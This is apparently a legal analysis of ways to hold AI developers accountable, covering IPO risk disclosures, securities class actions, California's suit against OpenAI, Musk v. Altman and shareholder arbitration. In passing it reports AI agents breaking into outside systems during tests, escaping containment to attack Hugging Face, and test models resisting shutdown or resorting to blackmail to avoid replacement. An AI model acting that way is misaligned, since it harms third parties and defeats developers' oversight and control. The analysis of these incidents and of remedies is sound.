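Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of AI that develops too fast for the company to evaluate. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models might gain access to other companies' systems and that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next.

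If a model sabotaged a customer's network next year and the shares collapsed, investors could hardly argue that Anthropic had concealed the possibility. They could still sue over a false statement about the present. For example, if the company said it tested every model before using it internally and it did not, a warning that tests might fail would not excuse the false claim.

Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A plaintiff in an oversight suit could also cite the filing's 93 pages of risk disclosures to show that directors understood the danger.

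### When "could" is misleading

A risk warning can mislead investors if the risk has already materialized. For example, a flaw in Alphabet's Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. Investors alleged that executives received an internal memo about it in 2018 and kept the flaw quiet, while Alphabet's quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court revived the suit in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024.

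A warning that something might happen is not always deceptive when it has already happened. In May 2026 another appeals court ruled for the clothing company Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand when it had already done so for its plus-size range. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) explains that the court contrasted "ubiquitous risks in the industry" with discrete risks tied to particular events. Wrong answers from a chatbot resemble the first kind of risk. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems is a particular event, so a warning that agents "could" do this would be hard to defend if one already had.

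Before its IPO filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the filing cites the recent incidents as an example of the danger of AI, which weakens any claim that Anthropic presented them as hypothetical.

The passage on self-preservation is less clear. NDTV quotes a warning that models "could" try to resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* treats this as a concern about future systems, while IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that, according to the filing, some models had already behaved this way. Even if the wording was hypothetical, defendants can argue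 that investors already knew of the behaviour, because Anthropic had published test results in 2025 in which a Claude model, in a fictional scenario, resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

A claim would be stronger if it involved a serious incident that nobody outside the company had heard about. The registration statement must be accurate when it takes effect, so if staff discovered a material incident after the first filing on October 26, the company would have had to disclose it in a later amendment. Directors who approved the text in October and asked no further questions would have trouble proving diligence.

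Promises outside the filing fall under Rule 10b-5. After the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the company later rushed out a model, investors would have to show that he did not mean the promise when he made it. They might compare it with the filing, which thezvi interprets to mean that Anthropic will adopt most of its proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does. But that comparison could also help Anthropic, because it had disclosed the condition to investors.

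No investor suit over Anthropic's offering seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit by advocacy groups, not shareholders, accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. It is too soon after the listing to infer much from the lack of an investor suit. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) notes that suits over initial public offerings typically follow about 300 days later, which for Anthropic would be September 2027.

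### How many AI suits there are, and how they end

Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. All 15 alleged fraud under Rule 10b-5 or the statute behind it, and only one added a Section 11 claim. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026), which classifies cases differently, found 18 in the same six months and 17 in all of 2025.

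Older cases show how such suits tend to end. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*, which gives the cases' status as of 2025.

| Year filed | AI suits | Dismissed | Settled | Continuing | Dismissal rate, AI suits | Dismissal rate, all other suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 38% | 56% |
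| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 51% |
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 57% | 46% |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 33% | 36% |

Of the 22 AI suits that had ended, 14 (64%) were dismissed. Cooley attributes the higher dismissal rate for AI suits in 2023 to judges' growing familiarity with AI, but one fewer dismissal that year would have put the rate below that for other suits. For all securities class actions from 2016 to 2025, judges granted 62% of the motions to dismiss that they decided.

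Settlements in AI cases have mostly been small. Shah, Riper and Nasta (2026), in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, counted eight settlements, with a median of about $4 million and an average of about $33 million. One $189 million settlement accounts for most of the average. Across all securities class actions in the first half of 2026, NERA put the median at $18 million and the average at $54 million.

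### Exaggerated abilities and exaggerated safety

Most of these suits concern sales and technology, not danger. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) sorted 87 suits filed from 2021 to March 2026 into overlapping groups. In 67, investors alleged that the company had misled them about demand for its AI products or how much those products would earn. In 37, they alleged "AI washing", meaning that the company exaggerated what its AI could do. The suits also included 25 about limitations or failures and 24 about risk disclosures, though the risks were often commercial, such as a delayed product. None of the cases these studies describe accuses a leading developer of misleading investors about models that escape control.

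The closest precedents involve self-driving vehicles. TuSimple, a self-driving truck company, settled for $189 million with investors who alleged that it had overstated its commitment to safety and rushed its road tests. One of its trucks had swerved across an Arizona motorway into a concrete barrier. Shah and colleagues also describe a suit over General Motors' Cruise robotaxis. The judge dismissed some claims as puffery but let investors pursue the allegation that the company had misrepresented how much human oversight the cars needed. An AI developer that overstated how closely people watch its agents would face a similar claim.

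Boeing's investors sued over its safety statements as well as its oversight. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed an order allowing them to proceed as a class, because they had not explained how they would measure how much the alleged falsehoods inflated the share price on any given day. The same difficulty would arise after an AI incident. If shares fall 20% on news that agents attacked a bank, part of the fall reflects expected fines and lost customers, and investors can recover only for the part caused by the exposure of an earlier falsehood. If the share price does not fall, they have no loss to recover, however badly the company misled them.

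### Who pays, and who is paid

The company and its insurers usually pay the settlement, and the money goes to people who bought at the inflated price, after their lawyers take a fee. Current shareholders bear the part that insurance does not cover. A pension fund that bought shares in the offering and kept them therefore funds part of its own payment, and legal fees reduce what it gets back.

Directors seldom pay with their own money. In the best-known exceptions, in 2005, former outside directors of WorldCom paid more than $20 million and those of Enron paid $13 million, after accounting frauds bankrupted both companies. Individuals face more risk when they make the statements themselves. In March 2026 a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

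A large company can also absorb the cost of settling. If all 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering lost $23 each, investors would lose about $22.5 billion. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that fraud cases settled for a median of 5.4% of estimated investor losses in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would pay about $1.2 billion, or less than 1% of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. The settlement might be smaller, since large cases tend to settle for a lower percentage of losses.

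A hospital damaged by an escaped agent would receive nothing from such a settlement. Chakravorti similarly complains that the filing counts harm to outsiders only where it might become a cost to Anthropic, and proposes that the company publish a second statement covering harm to everyone else.

### Whether these suits still improve safety

The best argument for disclosure suits is that the threat of one leads people to check a company's claims before anyone sues. Because Section 11 lets directors and underwriters defend themselves only by showing that they checked, their lawyers question managers and ask for documents before an offering. IBTimes Australia counted 22 underwriters on Anthropic's offering. A banker who asks for proof that a containment test took place may be the first outsider to do so. Derivative suits also often accompany disclosure suits. Brien and colleagues found a parallel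 derivative suit in 61% of the fraud cases that settled in the first half of 2026.

But companies can also respond by saying less or by warning about everything. thezvi thinks Anthropic's filing, despite its length, plays down the danger and treats making models behave as intended as a mostly routine problem. An investor can do little with that criticism in court, since judges rarely punish a company for its tone. A company can also disclose a serious danger accurately and then do nothing about it.

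California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish safety frameworks, and investors can compare each specific commitment in them with the company's conduct. Disclosure suits are therefore likely to discipline boards most where a developer has made a checkable claim, such as how it isolates its tests or who can stop them. They do much less about a danger that the company has described honestly and chosen to accept.

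## What people who hold no shares can do

Only shareholders can bring an oversight claim against the directors of a solvent Delaware company, so users and injured outsiders cannot. Employees can bring one only if they own shares, and options and unvested stock do not count.

If a company becomes insolvent, its creditors gain the right to sue on its behalf, because they then bear the loss. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a $2.25 million award that a committee of creditors had won against most of the directors and two officers of a bankrupt Pittsburgh nursing home. Victims with unpaid judgments against a bankrupt AI developer might benefit from a similar suit, but only after a disaster that cost more than the developer owned.

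Other outsiders need a claim of their own, or a public official willing to sue.

| Who acts | What they must prove | Are directors exposed? | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, under charity law | The charity or its directors departed from its purpose or breached their duties | Yes, the charity's directors | Repayment, changes in governance and, in some states, removal |
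| Attorney general, under consumer or nuisance law | The company deceived people, acted unfairly or illegally, or endangered the community | Only those who took part | Changes in conduct, civil penalties, return of money |
| User or advocacy group, under California consumer law | Similar misconduct, which also cost them money or property | Only those who took part | Changes in conduct and return of money, but no damages |
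| Donor | The recipient accepted a gift for a particular purpose and diverted it | Those responsible for the diversion | Return of money, changes in governance |
| Employee who reports a danger | The employer retaliated against a report that the law protects | Rarely | An end to the retaliation and, under some laws, compensation |
| Injured person | The company's fault caused the injury | Only those who took part | Damages |

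### Attorneys general and charities

A charity has no shareholders to hold its directors to its purpose, so the law gives that job mainly to the state attorney general. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets there. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion in assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With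 $167 Billion* (2026).

An attorney general can sue a charity's leaders personally. New York's attorney general sued leaders of the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights nonprofit. In 2024 a jury found that its longtime chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had cost it $5.4 million by breaching his duties, and a judge then barred him from any paid position there for ten years.

The equivalent at OpenAI would be a suit by an attorney general against the Foundation's directors for neglecting safety. This is the closest thing the public has to an oversight claim. The attorney general would still have to prove what the directors knew, but could subpoena documents before suing. Delaware lets nonprofits adopt exculpation clauses, so a claim for damages might require proof of bad faith, though a claim for an order improving the Foundation's oversight would not.

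Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no parent charity, so an attorney general would have to pursue them under laws that apply to any business.

### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

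That memorandum, published by the California Attorney General (2025), contains the more detailed terms. On the Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI agreed that:

- the committee would remain part of the nonprofit and oversee safety in both the development and the deployment of models;
- a contract would give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security;
- it could require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release;
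- its chair, Zico Kolter, would stay off the company's board but could attend all of its meetings and receive the safety information its directors received.

The memorandum secures the nonprofit's power over the company's board and the rule that directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions. It also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent of management. The nonprofit also had a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who did not serve on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

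Either side can take a dispute over the California memorandum to San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines, so the likely remedy is an order to comply. OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of its power to appoint directors. The notice period gives the attorney general time to sue but not the power to block the change. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposed change, and senior company staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter. Delaware's announcement entitles Jennings to advance notice of significant governance changes but mentions no court or penalty, so she would probably rely on her general power over charities.

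Members of the public cannot enforce either set of terms. Investors can make some use of them, because OpenAI had to write the mission-only rule into the company's charter. A shareholder with proof that directors knowingly put revenue ahead of safety could allege that the directors violated the charter, and a court would have less reason to defer to their business judgment.

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control illusory because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony that his committee had delayed models answers part of that complaint. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or explained which decisions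 it covers. This matters because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. If resuming the tests counted as a safety decision, the company needed the committee's approval. Otherwise, the committee had no say over one of the most dangerous decisions of the year.

Neither state is known to have gone to court to enforce these terms.

### California's suit against OpenAI

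On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws that apply to every business. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger or obstruct a whole community.

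The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 "Does", placeholders that California procedure allows for people or companies whose role the plaintiff does not yet know. Bonta has not named any director, but he could replace a placeholder with a director's name if evidence showed that the director personally took part in the alleged misconduct.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own policies and removing safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous. He does not need to prove that the board knew, because the law ordinarily attributes to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June therefore count directly against OpenAI.

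Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems, secure its testing environments and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The Associated Press reported that he also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices. The size of the penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. The agents took more than 17,000 actions in the attack, and if each counted as a violation, the penalty would be about $42.5 million. Counting misleading statements to users could produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court left in place $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

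OpenAI responded that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the deception claim. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids and warned against using it to regulate products. OpenAI can argue that its agents have so far harmed particular organisations, not the community as a whole. California can reply that agents able to escape onto the internet endanger everyone who uses it. The deception claim needs no new legal theory, since a judge can compare OpenAI's public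 assurances with its own account of what went wrong.

Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI has produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

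California also has a reason to go easy on AI developers. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, so the state bargained for more than safety. Bonta sued anyway, but investors and victims can't count on an elected official always doing so.

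Other states have focused on harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they ignored safety warnings and exposed children to a product they knew was risky (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida wants damages and an end to the practices. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own courts on similar grounds (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida's claims against Altman concern his own alleged conduct, not a failure as a director to supervise others, so an outside director who made no public statements and approved no particular product would be much harder to sue this way.

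### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, asking it to halt some AI development. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names only corporate entities as defendants, including the OpenAI Foundation, and seeks a court order but no money. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the goal as stopping the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

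Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike Bonta, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the misconduct. The groups can rely on a 2023 ruling in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna, because the association had diverted staff time to countering Aetna's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count, so each group would have to show that it had already spent something on responding to the developers' conduct.

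Much of their evidence comes from the developers' own executives. The groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They also cite Anthropic's amended filing for its public offering, submitted two days before the suit, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The groups would have had less to quote from a company that had kept quiet. The statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence that any particular practice is unfair or illegal.

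A judge who agreed with the groups would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to develop. Under this law, California courts can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The developers can also argue that the legislature has already chosen its approach, since SB 53 regulates developers without banning any model. The groups can reply that no statute permits agents to break into other people's computers. A judge reluctant to stop training could still order all five companies to meet stricter rules for containing their tests.

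Unlike voluntary restraint, a court order would bind all five developers, so none would fall behind the others by complying, though Chinese developers would be free to continue. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all voiced support in October for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

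### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk has made the most extensive attempt by a private person to enforce an AI developer's mission in court. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California, and he later added OpenAI's investor Microsoft as a defendant. The case is called *Musk v. Altman*.

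Musk's main claim was for breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the recipient must use it for that purpose. Attorneys general usually enforce such obligations, but the court let Musk take the claim to trial as a donor. California Attorney General Bonta did not join Musk, and when Musk named him as a party, he asked to be dismissed from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

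Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and used them to build a business worth about $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk also claimed that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions and that competing with Google required far more money than a charity could raise (The Decoder, 2026). They also accused him of suing to damage a competitor.

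Musk asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Musk's damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, roughly 3,500 times what he had given.

#### Why he lost

The three-week trial began in late April 2026. Because judges decide claims of this type, the nine jurors only advised Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. They heard about the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 and about a journal entry in which Brockman called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk.

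The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to have arisen after August 5, 2021. OpenAI argued that it had arisen much earlier, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. The judge had twice refused to decide this question before trial because the parties disagreed about the facts.

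On May 18 the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped there, as the verdict form required, and so never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and found substantial evidence to support it. Microsoft won on the same ground.

#### The appeal, and what the court left undecided

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But a party usually cannot appeal until the judge decides the whole case, and Musk's antitrust and competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. On May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle every remaining dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that by mid-August she had not granted the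 separate judgment and Musk had not filed an appeal.

An appeal would be unlikely to succeed. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought that findings of this kind could be appealed only in very rare circumstances. Appeals courts defer to a trial court's view of disputed facts, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact.

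As a result, no court has decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman breached it, or how far a nonprofit can go in turning its work into a business. Another early donor could sue over the October 2025 restructuring and, under the same three-year limit, might have until about October 2028. OpenAI would argue that this donor's deadline had also passed years ago. A donor who had attached written conditions to the gift and had no competing AI company would have a better case than Musk did. But even a complete victory for Musk would mainly have changed who owned and ran OpenAI, and he was not asking the court to decide how the company should test its models.

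### Evidence that shareholders can use later

Shareholders can use what the trial uncovered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that witnesses had called Altman dishonest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the case showed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and that Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. A shareholder could cite such ties to challenge a director's independence from Altman, though owning shares in the same company would probably not be enough.

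Employees can warn the board more directly. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to deal with it. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports, and the company's responses, with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. If an employee used that channel to make a specific report that agents were escaping from tests, the company would have to share it with the directors. If the directors ignored it, a shareholder would have much of the proof that is missing from the public record of the Hugging Face attack.

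Employees can also tell the SEC when a company makes misleading statements to investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives confidential documents to a shareholder's lawyer, so reporting to an official is safer. Bonta's office has invited anyone with information about OpenAI to come forward.

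People injured by a model can sue its developer for damages without having to prove anything about the board. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Injury suits can also prompt officials to act. After a family alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, Bonta discussed the case with Altman (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*).

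If an injury suit survives dismissal, the plaintiffs can get evidence that shareholders can seldom get through a records demand, such as engineers' emails and executives' sworn testimony. Judges often keep this evidence confidential until trial, and most injury cases settle before then. A shareholder may therefore learn little from the case unless it goes to trial, and the three-year limit on an oversight claim could expire during the wait.

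## Taking shareholder claims to private arbitration

Injury suits begin in open court, but some investors in AI developers may have to take their claims to private arbitration, where one or three people decide the dispute in place of a judge. Their decision binds both sides, and a court will usually set it aside only for serious faults, such as corruption or a refusal to hear important evidence. In June 2026 SpaceX, the owner of xAI, went public with bylaws that send some shareholder claims to arbitration. Fortune reported that pension funds had told the company they knew of no earlier major American offering with such a term.

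### How arbitration differs from court

| | Court | Conventional arbitration | Arbitration under SpaceX's bylaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Once a claim survives dismissal, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony | Arbitrators decide what to allow, often less than a judge would | Texas rules of evidence, plus the federal limits on early demands for documents |
| Privacy | Mostly public filings, hearings and rulings | Private | Private; filings in any later court review stay sealed where the law allows |
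| Reasons | Written for most important rulings | Depends on the rules chosen | Required |
| Precedent | Later judges follow or consider the ruling | None | None |
| Appeal | Full review of legal errors | Almost none | Full review, if courts accept this term |
| Group claims | Class actions allowed | Contracts usually bar them | Barred |

SpaceX uses the fast-track procedure of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation based in Paris. Under the rules that ICC (2026) brought into force on June 1, arbitrators must give reasons for their awards, but ICC gives copies only to the parties, though it sometimes lets academics read awards if they promise confidentiality and let ICC approve their text before they publish. The new rules also expressly require arbitrators to maintain confidentiality, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

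The fast track is meant to produce an award within six months of the first procedural conference, though the law firm Luther notes that the ICC has commonly allowed extensions. By comparison, securities class actions that settled in 2024 had taken a median of about three years, according to *Assessing the Benefits of Mandatory Individual Arbitration Over Securities Class Actions* (2025) by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group that has campaigned for shareholder arbitration for two decades.

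The informality of arbitration does not always benefit companies. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that a defendant facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to fear an arbitrator whose mistakes it cannot appeal. In his view, SpaceX's lawyers addressed this risk by reproducing federal securities litigation in arbitration, leaving out only the class action.

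### How an investor ends up in arbitration

A company can put an arbitration clause in its charter or bylaws. Courts treat those documents as a contract that shareholders agree to by buying shares, even if they haven't read it. Manesh thinks this generally applies to people who buy later on the market too, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. A SpaceX shareholder would therefore gain little by arguing that they never signed an arbitration agreement.

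The funds that finance a developer before it lists usually negotiate a shareholder agreement, which can include an arbitration clause. The drafters of Delaware's original limits on charters and bylaws said in 2015 that those limits do not apply to terms in an agreement signed by the shareholder.

Some private investors go further and promise not to sue at all. In *New Enterprise Associates 14 v. Rich* (2023), venture-capital funds had agreed not to challenge certain sales of a start-up. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that sophisticated investors can make such a promise if it is specific, but refused to let it protect directors who had deliberately harmed the investors. An oversight claim requires bad faith, so by the same reasoning such a promise should not block one. The claim also belongs to the company, so other shareholders could still bring it even if one investor had promised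 not to.

The two sides can also agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun. A developer and a large investor might both prefer a security expert to a judge and want to keep details of a software flaw private. However, they could not quietly move a derivative suit to arbitration, because a judge must normally approve its dismissal.

### The SEC's change of policy

For decades the SEC kept arbitration clauses out of public offerings without formally banning them. A company cannot sell shares until its registration statement takes effect, and it normally relies on SEC staff to speed that up. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle proposed a clause requiring individual arbitration, but dropped it after the staff refused to speed up its registration. In 2019 the staff let Johnson & Johnson keep a proposal for an arbitration bylaw off its shareholders' ballot, after a state attorney general advised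 that the bylaw would break state law. Hal Scott, president of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, had submitted the proposal as trustee of a family trust.

On September 17, 2025, the SEC announced that an arbitration clause would no longer affect whether it speeds up a registration. It relied on the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 law that requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and on Supreme Court rulings that apply the act broadly. According to the National Law Review, SEC chairman Paul Atkins later called the change one of the first steps in a plan to "make IPOs great again". The SEC did not endorse any particular clause and, as Consumer Finance Monitor points out, left the courts to decide how the act fits with state corporate law.

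### What Delaware and Texas allow

Under Section 115 of Delaware's corporation statute, a company may require shareholders to bring "internal corporate claims" in Delaware, but its charter and bylaws may not stop them from suing in the state's courts. These claims include any claim that directors breached their duties. Consumer Finance Monitor describes this rule as current law. A shareholder can therefore bring an oversight claim against the directors of Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or OpenAI Group in a public court, unless the shareholder has separately signed away that right.

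It is less clear whether a company can require arbitration of securities claims. Section 115(c), which took effect on August 1, 2025, covers other claims that shareholders bring about the company's business. It lets a company choose where shareholders sue, provided that they can still use "at least 1 court in this State" with power to hear the claim. For a claim of securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, that would be the federal court in Delaware. Most commentators, including Atkins, think this requirement rules out compulsory arbitration.

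Consumer Finance Monitor notes that Delaware's restrictions do not bind a Texas company such as SpaceX. Texas has also recently changed its corporate law to attract more companies. The limits in the two states therefore differ greatly, though two Freshfields lawyers argue that Delaware's are less strict than most people think.

#### The argument that Delaware permits arbitration

Gavril and Tsui, in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses*, note that Section 115(c) never mentions arbitration and applies to shareholders "acting in their capacity as stockholders" or suing on the company's behalf. A person can sue for securities fraud after selling every share, and holders of options or bonds can sue too. On this reading, someone who brings a fraud claim is suing as a buyer, not as a shareholder, so the section's limit does not apply.

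On their reading, Section 115(c) would still settle a disagreement between federal appeals courts. Boeing's bylaws once sent all derivative suits to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which cannot hear claims under the main federal securities statute. When a pension fund sued on Boeing's behalf over allegedly misleading voting materials about the 737 MAX, one appeals court refused in 2022 to apply the bylaw because doing so would have ended the claim. Another enforced a similar bylaw at Gap in 2023. Section 115(c) would guarantee at least one Delaware court that can hear such a case.

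The two lawyers add that Section 122(18) of the statute lets companies sign contracts with shareholders on terms that Section 115 would forbid in a charter. That helps with private investors, but a listed company cannot sign a contract with everyone who buys its shares on Nasdaq.

The main weakness of the argument is that a bylaw binds people because they are shareholders. If someone suing over fraud is not acting as a shareholder, it is harder to explain why a bylaw should send that person to arbitration. The legislative history also counts against the argument because, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, it indicates that Delaware meant to stop companies from forcing shareholder claims out of its courts and into arbitration.

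#### Whether federal law overrides Delaware

Gavril and Tsui argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides Section 115(c) even if that section forbids arbitration clauses. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act displaces any state law that prohibits the arbitration of a particular type of claim. If bylaws are a contract, a state should not be able to forbid arbitration in them.

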